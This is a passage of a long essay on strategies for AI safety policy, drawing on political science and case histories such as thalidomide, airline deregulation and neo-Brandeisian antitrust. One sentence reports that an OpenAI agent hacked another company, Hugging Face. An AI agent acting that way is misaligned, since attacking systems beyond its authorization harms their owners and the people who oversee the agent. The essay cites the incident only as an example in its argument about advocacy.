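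The natural reply is to build a separate alliance for each rule and let members keep voicing their own concerns in public. Segerie admires the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which got hundreds of organizations to make a single demand. He thinks AI safety groups should each give up their preferred version of a policy for a common one, and that which version they choose may matter less than uniting behind it. This is compatible with his position on the joint letter, because groups can compromise on a policy and still say openly what danger it is meant to address.

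Another fear is that AI safety will become identified with one party. Advocates worked with the Biden administration on its 2023 executive order on AI, and many Republicans then opposed whatever Biden had supported. Trump revoked the order. Green-Lowe thinks this opposition is broad but weak. He advises advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties and to hire staff from both. He also estimates that about four hours of training will stop most well-meaning people from comparing AI to climate change or COVID at work. According to Segerie, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in Congress had discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence by mid-2026, although discussing a danger commits a politician to very little.

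The executive order is an odd example to use against coalitions, because its supporters had mostly won over experts and officials in one administration and had not built an alliance that included the other party. A broader coalition might have protected them from this problem.

The hardest objection to answer is that a successful alliance may get the wrong rule passed. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that useful AI policies keep changing along with the technology. The right rule depends, for example, on how good Chinese models are and how much computing goes into training a model compared with running it. A mass movement needs a demand that stays the same, and it cannot easily tell its supporters that last year's was mistaken. Its members may not even agree on a demand. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among striking Hollywood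 writers, towns protesting against data centers and researchers who study superintelligence.

Segerie replies that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than locking in a flawed rule. People who think the chance is much lower have no reason to accept this, and a broad alliance will include many of them. A high risk also makes it more important to choose a rule that works.

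Allies could avoid some of the trouble by agreeing on a procedure, such as an independent audit before each release, and letting an agency update the tests. A union and a superintelligence researcher could both support that for their own reasons. But the rule's strength would then depend on the officials who write the tests, and allies who never agreed on why they wanted the rule would have given those officials little guidance about what the tests are for.

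## The case for preparing and waiting for a crisis

Milton Friedman thought that events would determine when policy changed, whereas Hayek expected persuasion to bring the policies he wanted and Green-Lowe put his hopes in lobbying. "Only a crisis—actual or perceived—produces real change", Friedman wrote in 1982, in a new preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He thought that what governments then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around", so he saw it as his job to work out alternatives and keep them available until they were needed.

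Friedman had seen opinion change a good deal. No major national publication in the United States reviewed *Capitalism and Freedom* in 1962, but they all reviewed *Free to Choose*, the 1980 book in which he and his wife Rose presented the same philosophy. He attributed the change to experience, including the Vietnam War, inflation, high taxes and the disappointing records of Russia and China, rather than to his own books or Hayek's. He thought Barry Goldwater and Ronald Reagan ran for president on essentially the same program, yet Goldwater lost overwhelmingly in 1964 and Reagan won overwhelmingly in 1980.

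Friedman's tally suggests that a crisis and a ready idea are often not enough. The 1962 book listed fourteen things he thought the government should not do, such as setting tariffs and supporting prices. By the time he wrote the new preface, the government had stopped only one, the peacetime draft, and had moved further from his position on many of the others. This was an early count, since Reagan had not been in office long, but the ideas had been available for twenty years.

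### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon gave a fuller account of how ideas and crises meet in his 1984 study of the US federal government. He described problems, policies and politics as three separate streams that have to come together. He rejected the idea that these follow in order, with politicians noticing a problem, officials drawing up options and politicians choosing the best one. As *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains, politicians' attention often moves to another problem before anyone can develop a solution from scratch.

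The problem stream consists of everything policymakers might worry about, but they pay serious attention to only a fraction of it. A disaster can draw their attention to a problem, especially if it confirms a worry people already had.

The policy stream moves more slowly. Researchers, congressional staff, officials and interest groups circulate and rework proposals, often for years, in a process Kingdon called "softening". The proposals that survive look workable and affordable, fit the specialists' values and have a reasonable chance of being accepted by the public and elected officials. Many were first proposed to solve a different problem.

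The politics stream determines whether the people in power want to act. They may change their minds because they sense a shift in the national mood, but often it takes a new government or a new majority in Congress.

When the streams meet, a policy window opens, but somebody has to use it. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They are often politicians or leaders of interest groups who have a favorite proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. Most windows close before anyone can use them. A finished proposal can help keep a window open, because policymakers may give a problem lasting attention only if they know a solution exists.

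Unlike Friedman, Kingdon did not think a crisis was always necessary, since an election can also open a policy window. His account of softening requires more preparation than having ideas lying around. A proposal that like-minded researchers have written and filed away has not gone through softening, because nobody has found out what officials and interest groups would accept.

The model is easier to apply than to test. Scholars published 311 substantial applications of it between 2000 and 2014, but Cairney and Zahariadis worry that its flexibility makes it hard to say exactly what each part means or causes. A historian can usually find a problem, a proposal and a willing politician after any law has passed.

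### Why many disasters change nothing

Kingdon never defined a focusing event precisely. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, defined it in a way that researchers could measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses his definition. A "potential focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or suggests that harm could follow. The harm is concentrated in a particular area or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland included "potential" because nobody can know in advance whether an event will have much effect on politics.

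Many disasters have little effect on policy. Public concern fades as the costs of a remedy become clear, and a single event rarely leads to change unless similar ones came before it. On divisive subjects, each side heavily promotes its own account of the problem to leave less room for its rivals. Even a new law may only give more money to existing programs. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress, but *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) introduces fourteen new studies in which crises often led to limited or merely symbolic change. One of these studies covered 21 years of Israeli cabinet meetings and found that prime ministers rarely made last-minute changes to the agenda during crises, because their coalition partners had negotiated over it.

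Slow disasters fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event badly. COVID-19 dominated the news and Congress's agenda, but experts had expected a pandemic, and the harm was spread over many months and most of the world. DeLeo and colleagues found little sign that, by early 2021, the government had learned lessons it could apply to similar hazards. If AI caused harm gradually, for example by taking over jobs or decisions a few at a time, there might never be a focusing event.

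Mass shootings are sudden and get enormous attention, but they do not reliably help people who want stricter gun laws, because the party in power decides how to respond. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) found that US state legislators introduced 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions doubled. The shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws tightening restrictions.

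### How a bill about prices became a drug safety law

The 1962 amendments to US drug law are a good example of Kingdon's model, and the policy came before the problem. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began hearings on the price of medicines. According to John Swann, historian of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, a former drug company executive surprised people by remarking that some products didn't work. At the time, companies had to show that a new drug was safe but generally not that it was effective. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 to lower prices and give the FDA more control over drug testing. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it.

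Thalidomide, a German sedative that companies sold in more than 40 countries, caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it because the evidence of its safety was poor. But its American distributor had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for trials, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Seventeen American babies had birth defects linked to the drug.

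The thalidomide disaster created an opening for reform only after it was widely publicized. Doctors in Germany and Australia identified the cause in late 1961, and Germany took the drug off the market. Helen Taussig, an American cardiologist who had seen the effects in Europe, told Congress about them the next year, but the press ran only a couple of reports. In July 1962 Kefauver's staff gave the story to the *Washington Post* to revive his stalling bill. The *Post* put it on the front page, and the rest of the press followed. In August President Kennedy warned Americans that they might have the drug at home. Both houses passed a revised bill unanimously on October 2, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012).

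The new law was an odd match for the disaster, because its most important provision required companies to prove that a drug was effective. Thalidomide seemed effective as a sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the US market under the existing safety law. FDA officials drafted other provisions, though, specifically to prevent a similar disaster. Kefauver lost much of what he had originally wanted. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that Congress removed most of the measures meant to increase price competition.

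Britain took much longer to pass a law after the same disaster. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of another drug, describes how Britain soon set up a drug safety committee and a system for reporting side effects. But Parliament did not pass the Medicines Act until 1968, and it took effect only in 1971, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. Kefauver already had a bill ready, which may explain some of the difference. However, British officials were also debating reform when the disaster became public, and in the 1950s they had avoided price controls partly to protect drug exports.

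The American law has lasted. Half a century later, the FDA still relied on the law's standards of evidence, and Swann thinks the law made the public expect the government to protect them, which is a form of policy feedback. The 1938 law that Kelsey applied had a similar origin. Bills to strengthen drug regulation had stalled in Congress until 1937, when a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed patients. But these two laws are well known partly because they lasted, so we can't infer from them how often crisis laws last.

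### Preparing for an AI crisis

JohnofCharleston's essay *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2025, applies Friedman's theory to AI policy in Washington. He says policymakers are easy to meet and often agree with arguments for AI safety, but then nothing happens. Green-Lowe would blame industry lobbying and a shortage of advocates. JohnofCharleston thinks policymakers are mostly waiting for a crisis, because they believe pushing for a radical policy before then is pointless. If an advocate asks them to push for one anyway, they conclude that the advocate doesn't understand how policy changes. They remain friendly but stop taking the advocate's suggestions.

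He advises advocates to write proposals that the government could implement and to publish predictions of the crises that might call for them. They should let weak opportunities pass. When a good enough crisis arrives, they should say they predicted it and present their proposals. He adds that it helps if they really did predict it.

Whittlestone also recommends drafting blueprints for regulation that is politically impossible now but might become possible after an AI failure or a startling new capability. Meanwhile, she would still have other groups continue with persuasion and with policies that have other benefits. She was writing after interest in AI safety had fallen sharply. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, but by 2025 the series had become the "AI Action Summit", where US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

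Under a 2026 proposal, advocates would take a more active part in the crisis itself by publicizing the AI incidents that best show the need for their policies, especially those that would worry a nontechnical official concerned with national security. The reasoning is that people accept the burdens of a law when they have felt the harm it addresses. When an OpenAI agent hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, most people had no reason to feel affected. A similar attack on a hospital or an airport might have led to demands for incident reporting and legal liability. The lack of a recent attack might also explain why Congress has not required screening of DNA orders, even though the idea has very little opposition.

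Kefauver's staff did much the same thing when they took a story to the *Post*, and that story was true and important. But people who choose incidents to fit a policy will be tempted to exaggerate the connection. If officials notice, they will have less reason to believe the next "Called it" claim.

### Haste and rival plans

The most common complaint about crisis laws is that legislators pass them too quickly. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance, the month after the September 11 attacks and before any investigation was complete. Leaders can also use a crisis for something only loosely related to it. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, gives the example of George W. Bush and Dick Cheney using the political climate after September 11 to argue for invading Iraq. Attention to one danger can also weaken defenses against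 another. Birkland found that the focus on homeland security after the attacks helped erode the government's ability to manage natural disasters, a weakness that Hurricane Katrina exposed (Scholars Strategy Network, *Thomas A. Birkland*).

Supporters of preparation can reply that this is why somebody should write a careful draft beforehand. The 1962 law partly supports them. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) calls the law "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and blames it for entrenching animal tests, even though thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. But the law's requirement that drugs be effective came out of hearings that had begun three years earlier, so it was hardly a panic measure. However, a draft on AI would need regular revision to stay useful, and somebody would have to pay for that.

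Rival groups can prepare as well, and the same event may seem to support their plans. One commenter on the LessWrong essay imagined a country carrying out an almost entirely automated invasion, and expected other governments to respond by building stronger AI weapons. Christopher Poliquin, a researcher on the gun study, told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun-control advocates to be better informed and readier with specific policies than in the past. Such preparation should help with undecided legislators, but advocates also need votes if opponents control the legislature. It's hard to build an alliance from nothing in the few weeks that a window may stay open.

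### If the crisis comes too late, or never comes

Another commenter asked what would happen if no crisis came before it was too late. Governments could not undo the harm thalidomide did to children, but they could still withdraw the drug and change the law. If the first unmistakable AI disaster were a permanent loss of human control, nobody could use the plans prepared for a crisis.

One reply is that smaller accidents will probably come first. Americans changed their drug law after a disaster that happened mostly abroad, so even a near miss can make new regulation possible. But that near miss got national attention only after more than half a year and a deliberate leak. People who think AI could become uncontrollable with little warning can't count on that much time.

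Advocates may not need a crisis. Grossmann (2014), in *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities*, drew on 268 histories of US domestic policy since 1945, which identified 790 significant changes. For half of these, no historian credited events, media coverage or public opinion. Even where historians did, they usually credited compromises or coalitions inside government as well. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, gun control received unusually long media coverage and had overwhelming public support, but Congress could not agree on a bill. By contrast, Congress passed student loan reform in 2010 with little public attention.

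This is strong evidence against Friedman's claim that only a crisis produces real change, although it relies on historians' judgments about causes. A defender could say that Friedman meant radical changes, which Grossmann did not count separately. JohnofCharleston makes a version of this claim, that most changes outside the Overton window come from advocates exploiting a crisis. But one of his readers pointed out that the second Trump administration had made many such changes without an immediate crisis. Calling whatever worried the administration a "perceived" crisis would make the claim impossible to disprove. Kingdon's model fits the example better, because a new government can open a policy window by itself.

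When historians named a cause for an issue reaching the agenda, it was most often a war or a recession. Those are closer to the long troubles that Friedman thought had changed people's minds than to Birkland's sudden disasters. An AI proposal may therefore get its chance because of a recession or an election that has little to do with AI, and advocates who prepare only for an AI accident could miss that chance.

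## Did think-tank campaigns change policy?

Free-market economists spent decades trying to persuade judges, journalists and officials, and policy then moved in their direction. Their persuasion may have caused the change, but inflation, elections and business pressure were pushing the same way, so the economists may only have supplied arguments for a change that would have happened anyway. The economics course for American federal judges offers the best chance to distinguish these explanations, because researchers can compare each judge's behavior before and after the course.

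### Two weeks of economics

The lecturers on Henry Manne's two-week course included Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson, although one regular instructor recalled that the liberals got safe topics, such as supply and demand. Judges appointed by both parties attended, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who took two of Manne's seminars and wrote that the teaching was "far more intense than the Florida sun".

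Ash and colleagues published their study of the course in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in February 2026. They used difference-in-differences to compare judges who attended at different times, because the rulings of judges who never attended were already following a different path. As an invented example, suppose Judge A takes the course in 1980 and Judge B, on the same court, takes it in 1986. Between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, A's rate of voting against regulators rises from 40% to 60%, while B's rises from 40% to 45%. B's 5-point rise shows what was happening on that court anyway, so subtracting it from A's 20-point rise gives an estimated effect of 15 points. Courts mostly assign cases to judges at random, so the difference is probably not due to A getting different cases.

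The method would mislead if judges signed up just as they were turning against regulation, so the admission rule matters. From 1977 into the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could take. Manne admitted them first come, first served, and late applicants had to wait for another session, so the year a judge attended depended partly on how quickly he or she had applied. Manne did not pick the judges himself, partly because he feared being accused of recruiting the ones his donors wanted. Among the judges who attended, party did not predict the year of attendance, though older judges tended to go earlier.

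Ash and colleagues scored appeals court opinions by how closely the wording resembled a list of terms such as "externalities", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". In the six years after the course, scores rose by about 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move an average opinion to roughly the 64th percentile. Appeals judges also became 16 or 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labor and environmental agencies. Trial judges became 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison.

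The sentencing result is surprising because the course did not emphasize criminal law. Economists then argued that harsh penalties deter crime, and judges may have applied this reasoning in sentencing. In a 1993 case, Grady Jolly, a judge who had taken the course, rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to make local companies pay for a new water supply after groundwater contamination. He called the plan arbitrary and objected to the agency's "unrestrained spending discretion". Other courts have cited the ruling more than 200 times. The agency could now do less under the statute, even though Congress had not amended it.

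### How far to trust the result

The course's effect on judges' language faded. It was large in opinions from before 1987 but close to zero across all the years in the data. Judges who never attended were also learning to write like economists, and when Ash and colleagues include them in the comparison, the course has no significant effect on language. For many judges, the course probably brought forward a change that would have happened anyway.

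The effect on votes against agencies looks steadier, but the study cannot show how long it lasted, because the comparison judges eventually took the course too and after a few years none were left. In most versions of the analysis, judges' votes on these agencies were already shifting in the three years before they attended. That earlier shift disappears in some reasonable alternative versions, but Ash and colleagues concede that some judges may already have been growing more conservative when they signed up. The results for language and agency votes also do not hold if the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of each judge's year on the bench.

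Ash and colleagues suggest that the course could account for 10% of the rise in judicial conservatism from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. They multiply an effect of 5 percentage points by the 40% of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. This estimate deserves little weight because the margin of error for the 5-point effect easily includes zero.

It is also unclear how much the lectures themselves persuaded judges. Manne's center kept sending judges reading material and invitations after they went home, and Republican appointees who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. If the network mattered more than the lectures, a course without a network would achieve less.

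Judges were also an unusually good audience for these courses. They have lifetime jobs and wide discretion, and a single vote on a three-judge panel can decide a case, whereas a legislator persuaded by a course still needs a majority to pass a law.

### What the donors were buying

Manne promoted the course to companies mainly for its possible effect on antitrust law, which restricts monopolies and mergers. He wrote to eleven major corporations asking for $10,000 each, and ten paid within a few weeks. Yet the evidence of the course's effects is weakest for antitrust. An earlier abstract by Ash and colleagues listed laxer antitrust enforcement among those effects, but the later version omits the claim. There were only about 100 cases to study, so most of the estimates are too noisy to interpret.

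Manne told the story of the eleven letters to Steven Teles, whose book *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) is the best-known history of this campaign. Teles warns against a "myth of diabolical competence", the belief that conservative donors always knew what they were doing. In the 1970s they funded public-interest law firms that stayed close to local business interests and achieved little. Later firms chose their cases on principle and did better. Law and economics and the Federalist Society also built up a supply of professors, clerks and future judges, and their backers did not ask for quick victories. Teles's account supports the case for patience, but it also shows that people with the same money and general aims could fail for a decade.

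### The Institute's hits and misses

John Blundell, a former head of the Institute of Economic Affairs, gave the institute much of the credit for the climate in which Margaret Thatcher governed. Davies (2019), in *Think-tanks, policy formation, and the ‘revival’ of classical liberal economics*, gives a more modest account, although he works there too. He is arguing against the belief that free-market thinkers carried out a master plan.

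According to Davies, there was no plan. The founders came from three camps: individualists who had opposed the growth of government since the 1920s, old-fashioned Liberals who disliked the new welfare state, and business-minded Conservatives. Their early pamphlets were about how markets might work in areas such as public libraries, blood donation and telephones. The pamphlets made no general case against the postwar order and rarely mentioned privatization, which later became one of Thatcher's best-known policies.

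The breakthrough came in the early 1970s, when British governments were trying to keep prices stable and employment full while leaving unions free to bargain, and could not do all three at once. The Institute began to argue that inflation came from the money supply and that wage and price controls were useless. The Conservative politician Enoch Powell had said the same about inflation since the 1960s. Other Conservatives picked up such ideas partly from American Republicans, and Davies thinks these contacts mattered more to politicians than the Institute's events did. Sympathetic journalists, such as Samuel Brittan of the *Financial Times*, spread the case in the press, much as Hayek had hoped. But Thatcher won the party leadership in 1975 largely by luck, and she would not have stood if her ally Keith Joseph had run.

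The Institute failed to change policy in other areas. From the 1960s onward, it argued for school vouchers, which would let parents spend public money at a school of their choice, but Thatcher's government centralized control of schools instead. The Institute's plans to move welfare away from the state also failed. On privatization, ministers often chose the policy first and then asked other think tanks for the details.

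This comparison is more informative than the usual success story because the persuader was the same in both cases. The Institute used similar methods on inflation and schools, often in the same years, but only inflation policy changed. Better persuasion is unlikely to explain that difference. A more plausible explanation is that economic policy was in crisis and politicians were looking for a way out.

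The persuasion may still have helped. Davies credits think tanks with keeping an idea in public view so that politicians can take it up if a crisis comes, which is close to Friedman's theory. With no alternative in circulation, ministers facing the inflation of the 1970s might have tried yet more controls. But Powell and the Republicans were circulating the same alternative, so Britain might have found it without the Institute.

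### How the airlines lost their regulator

American airline deregulation is better evidence that ideas can change policy, because most of the affected industry opposed it. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge, and in forty years it did not admit one new major airline. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), ask how Congress came to abolish a system that suited nearly every group organized enough to defend it.

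Economists had been criticizing the Board since the early 1950s. Their best evidence came from California and later Texas, where airlines that flew only within the state were outside the Board's control and charged about half as much as regulated airlines for similar distances. For some twenty years this research had almost no effect on policy.

In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy, advised by the Harvard law professor Stephen Breyer, held hearings that turned the economists' findings into a question any voter could follow: why did it cost so much more to fly from Boston to Washington than from Los Angeles to San Francisco? Prices were rising fast, and both President Ford and President Carter wanted to show progress against inflation. In 1977 Carter put Alfred Kahn, an economist who had written a major work on regulation, in charge of the Board. Kahn allowed discount fares and opened routes without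 waiting for Congress. Planes filled and airlines made good profits, which undermined the industry's warnings of chaos.

An odd alliance backed the bill, including Ralph Nader's consumer advocates, the American Conservative Union, the National Association of Manufacturers and the retailer Sears. United, the largest airline, broke with its rivals and supported deregulation. The Senate passed its bill 83 to 9, and the House passed its own 363 to 8. Carter signed the law in October 1978, and the Board closed at the end of 1984.

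The economists gave Kennedy an agreed remedy for his complaint about fares, and Kennedy brought attention to research that might otherwise have stayed in the journals for another decade. Because of Kahn, Congress could see results by 1978 instead of voting on a forecast. The alliance's contribution is harder to assess. It gave members of both parties a reason to vote yes, but the margins suggest that the bill had more votes than it needed. Derthick and Quirk put more weight on officials who had come to believe the economists than on pressure from organized groups. Trucking supports their view, since Congress loosened trucking regulation in 1980 over the objections of both the trucking companies and the Teamsters union.

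The timing fits Hayek's theory less well. The economists had persuaded one another long before 1975, but policy did not change until a senator, two presidents and a regulator had their own reasons to act.

### Removing rules and making them

All these campaigns succeeded most clearly at removing or weakening rules. Judges voted against agencies, Britain gave up wage controls, and Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board. People who want to regulate a technology are trying to add or strengthen rules, and there are good reasons to expect that to be harder.

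A single judge can block a rule, and a regulator such as Kahn can stop enforcing one. Anyone who wants a new rule has to find legal authority for it, draft it, hire people to apply it and defend it in court, and opponents can attack at every step. Removing a rule also requires little follow-up work, whereas a safety rule stops working if its inspectors leave.

Economists could also offer the same remedy, more competition, for airlines, trucking and many other industries. People who agree that an industry needs regulating may still disagree about how. Companies will often pay to weaken rules that cost them money, as Manne's fundraising showed.

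But the Institute's worst failures, on schools and welfare, were also attempts to reduce the state's role. The reforms it could not undo came partly from an earlier campaign of ideas, by people such as William Beveridge, whose 1942 report shaped Britain's welfare state. The services they created had millions of users by the time the Institute attacked them. So ideas can help to build lasting institutions, which are hard to remove when many people would notice the loss. Few voters, by contrast, felt any loyalty to the Civil Aeronautics Board. Most safety rules are probably more like the Board than like free schooling, because their benefits are hard to see.

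Historians may also have paid disproportionate attention to free-market campaigns because those campaigns succeeded so visibly. A campaign of ideas for more regulation would be a better test.

### The antitrust revival

Since the 1980s, American courts have mostly judged mergers and monopolies by whether they raise prices or otherwise harm consumers. Economists and lawyers linked to the University of Chicago had spent decades promoting this standard. In 2017 a Yale law student, Lina Khan, argued that the standard could not account for the harm done by a company like Amazon. Her allies became known as neo-Brandeisians, after Louis Brandeis, an early twentieth-century Supreme Court justice who distrusted big business. Four years later Khan was running the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. Auer and Radic, in *The Legacy of Neo-Brandeisianism*,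 call this shift arguably one of the fastest policy swings in the history of antitrust.

Results came more slowly. Crane (2025), in *Neo-Brandeis Goes to Washington*, concludes that "the revolution did not happen". The two agencies challenged 49 mergers in fiscal year 2022, their busiest under Biden for which Crane had figures, compared with 55 in 2001 under George W. Bush. Moss (2026), in *“Anti-Monopoly” Antitrust Enforcement*, also finds that the movement's more ambitious legal theories had limited success in court. A 2026 audit in City Journal, a conservative magazine hostile to Khan, gives the fate of her main projects:

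| Project | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nationwide ban on noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining rivals | A Texas court struck it down in August 2024, and the FTC dropped its appeals in September 2025 |
| Longer form for companies that plan to merge | A Texas court struck it down in February 2026, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold |
| "Click-to-cancel" rule, to make subscriptions easy to end | An appeals court struck it down because the FTC had skipped a required analysis |
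| Broader definition of unfair competition | Khan's successor withdrew it |
| Lawsuit against Amazon | Trial due in March 2027 |
| Tougher merger guidelines, 2023 | Still in use |

This seems to strongly support the idea that making rules is harder than removing them. Khan's term includes a small example. In September 2021 the FTC voted 3 to 2 to withdraw its year-old guidelines on mergers between companies at different stages of production, without replacing them. The Justice Department also scrapped guidance that had protected some hospital mergers. Neither withdrawal needed a court's approval. But when the FTC tried to bind companies with new rules, it had to convince judges that it had the authority and had followed the procedure.

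Another explanation is haste. Crane points out that the Chicago School taught students, lawyers and judges for decades before it won in the courts and agencies, whereas the neo-Brandeisians took power "very early in the trajectory of their movement". But the Chicago campaign also weakened enforcement, while Khan's tried to strengthen it, so comparing the two cannot show whether speed or direction mattered.

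More years of teaching would not have fixed everything either. The court that rejected the noncompete ban held that the FTC lacked authority to issue it, and a court struck down the click-to-cancel rule on procedural grounds. A judge who fully agreed with Khan's article could have ruled the same way. City Journal suggests that a narrower noncompete rule might have survived, which seems plausible.

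### What Khan's successors kept

The best sign of a lasting change in belief is that Khan's opponents kept the 2023 merger guidelines. Her Republican successor, Andrew Ferguson, announced that they were still the FTC's framework, according to Axinn's *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect*. Lambert (2025), in *‘New Right’ Antitrust*, complains that Trump's officials have retained essential features of the neo-Brandeisian approach while using it for conservative ends. This resembles Clinton and Blair accepting free-market ideas. But Ferguson kept the guidelines partly to give companies stability, so he may value their being settled as much as their content. The guidelines also aren't legally binding, so judges can ignore them.

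Enforcement is more doubtful. Gail Slater, the Justice Department's antitrust head, broadly shared Khan's suspicion of large technology companies. She resigned in February 2026 at the White House's request, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster (Correct)* (2026). By July a senior official had told the department's antitrust lawyers to favor settlements over trials, and the FTC had tentatively settled one of Khan's last cases, against the alcohol distributor Southern Glazer's. Sauer (2026), in *Trump team runs away from Khanservatism*, welcomed both changes. The department's defenders deny that its enforcement has weakened. The Regulatory Review's *A Year at the Justice Department’s Antitrust Division* (2026) cites its action against RealPage, which barred the company from giving landlords their competitors' current prices to help them set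 rents. The FTC has also lost some protection from the White House, because a Supreme Court decision left it as answerable to the president as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

Much of the movement's remaining activity is outside the federal government. State attorneys general took on Paramount's deal for Warner Bros. Discovery and Nexstar's for the broadcaster Tegna in the first half of 2026, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026*. New York City, whose mayor Khan had advised, adopted its own click-to-cancel rules in July, according to Techdirt. Later that month the mayor chose her to lead the city's Economic Development Corporation, as Parks (2026) reported in *Mamdani appoints former FTC chief Lina Khan to manage city's business growth*. The movement's ideas still have supporters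 with some power, but a city rule covers far fewer people than the federal one it replaces, and a new mayor or another lawsuit could undo it.

The movement has therefore changed what some officials in both parties think, but it has produced few binding federal rules. Crane would wait several decades before judging it. That is reasonable given how long the Chicago School took, but until then it will be hard to tell whether the movement is succeeding or fading.

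### What would settle the question

To avoid studying only the successes, researchers could list everything that the Institute of Economic Affairs and its rivals recommended before 1979 and record what governments adopted. Davies's examples of successes and failures are a rough start, though he chose them knowing the outcomes. The list should include failed campaigns for regulation, which may be the hardest to find because think tanks that persuade nobody are likely to close before historians study them.

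Experiments could show whether persuasion lasts. The organizers of a popular course could admit applicants by lottery, and researchers could follow the winners and losers for twenty years. The losers would have to stay out of the course permanently, to provide the comparison that the study of Manne's judges lacked. If the losers came to the same views within a few years, as many judges did with economic language, the course would only have sped up the change. Ash and colleagues cite a shorter experiment by Hjort and others, who told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about the results of policy research. The mayors changed their beliefs and their policies.

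Mayors and judges, however, can act on a new belief without assembling a majority, so experiments on them cannot show whether ideas work without a coalition. Legislatures would be a better test, and the antitrust movement may provide the cases. Stacy Mitchell argues in ProMarket's *The Future of the Neo-Brandeisian Movement* that the movement is now advancing in the states. If sponsors introduce similar bills in many states, researchers could survey legislators' beliefs beforehand and record which groups joined each campaign. Hayek's theory predicts that the bills will pass where legislators already believe in them. If they pass mainly where small businesses and unions campaigned together, regardless of legislators' earlier beliefs, the evidence will favor the coalition builders' view.

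## Do narrowly won rules last?

Courts struck down several of Lina Khan's rules within a few years. People who want to change ideas first would say this usually happens to rules made before enough people believe in them. If they are right, policies that won barely half the vote should be especially easy to undo. The best evidence comes from Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, who traced what later happened to more than 800 state policies put to close referendums since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) includes the abstract of his paper.

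### Near ties as an experiment

Simply comparing measures that passed with those that failed would be misleading. Popular measures are more likely both to pass and to stay in force, so measures that passed could outlast those that failed even if the vote itself made no difference.

Freitas-Groff therefore looked only at measures that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, which is usually 50%. A measure that got 50.4% of the vote was probably about as popular as one that got 49.6%, and bad weather or a late advertisement could have determined whether it passed. So if narrow winners are in force much more often than narrow losers decades later, passing is the likely reason.

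Economists call this method regression discontinuity. For each measure, the researcher records the vote share and whether the policy was in force, say, 40 years later. The researcher then fits one line to the measures that failed and another to those that passed. The gap between the lines at the threshold is the estimated effect of passing. If passing made no lasting difference, the lines would meet there.

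The method works only if nobody can arrange to land just above the threshold. That assumption is safe for a statewide election but less safe for a legislature, whose leaders count votes beforehand and can hold back a bill that would lose by one vote.

### What a narrow win is worth

Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a referendum makes the policy more than 40 percentage points likelier to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later.

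If 100 measures barely pass and 100 barely fail, just under 80 of the winners are in force a century later. Just under 40 of the losers are also in force, because their supporters got them adopted later. The losers show what would have happened to the winners if they had fallen just short. So about 40 of the 80 surviving winners would have been in force anyway, and the other 40 are in force because they won the vote.

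About 80 of every 100 narrow winners were still in place after a century, which fits poorly with the idea-shapers' prediction. Looking only at the winners would mean crediting the vote with all 80, while assuming that good ideas win in the end would mean crediting it with none.

A campaign can claim only part of the effect of passing a measure, because the measure might have passed without the campaign's last push. Suppose passage raises the chance that the policy is in force a century later by 40 percentage points. A campaign that raises the measure's chance of passing from 45% to 55% then adds 10% of that, or 4 points.

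The gain looks larger in years. The gap between winning and losing measures is near 100 percentage points just after the vote and still about 40 points a century later. Passing therefore adds at least 40 years in force, on average, over that century, and the campaign in the example can expect to add at least four. Freitas-Groff says that effective altruist organizations had typically credited a successful policy campaign with about five extra years. He estimates that passing adds 100 years or more, but this assumes that the gap keeps closing slowly after the first century, which nobody has observed. Even the estimate of the gap at 100 years depends on measures from the first quarter of the twentieth century, since later ones are not old enough.

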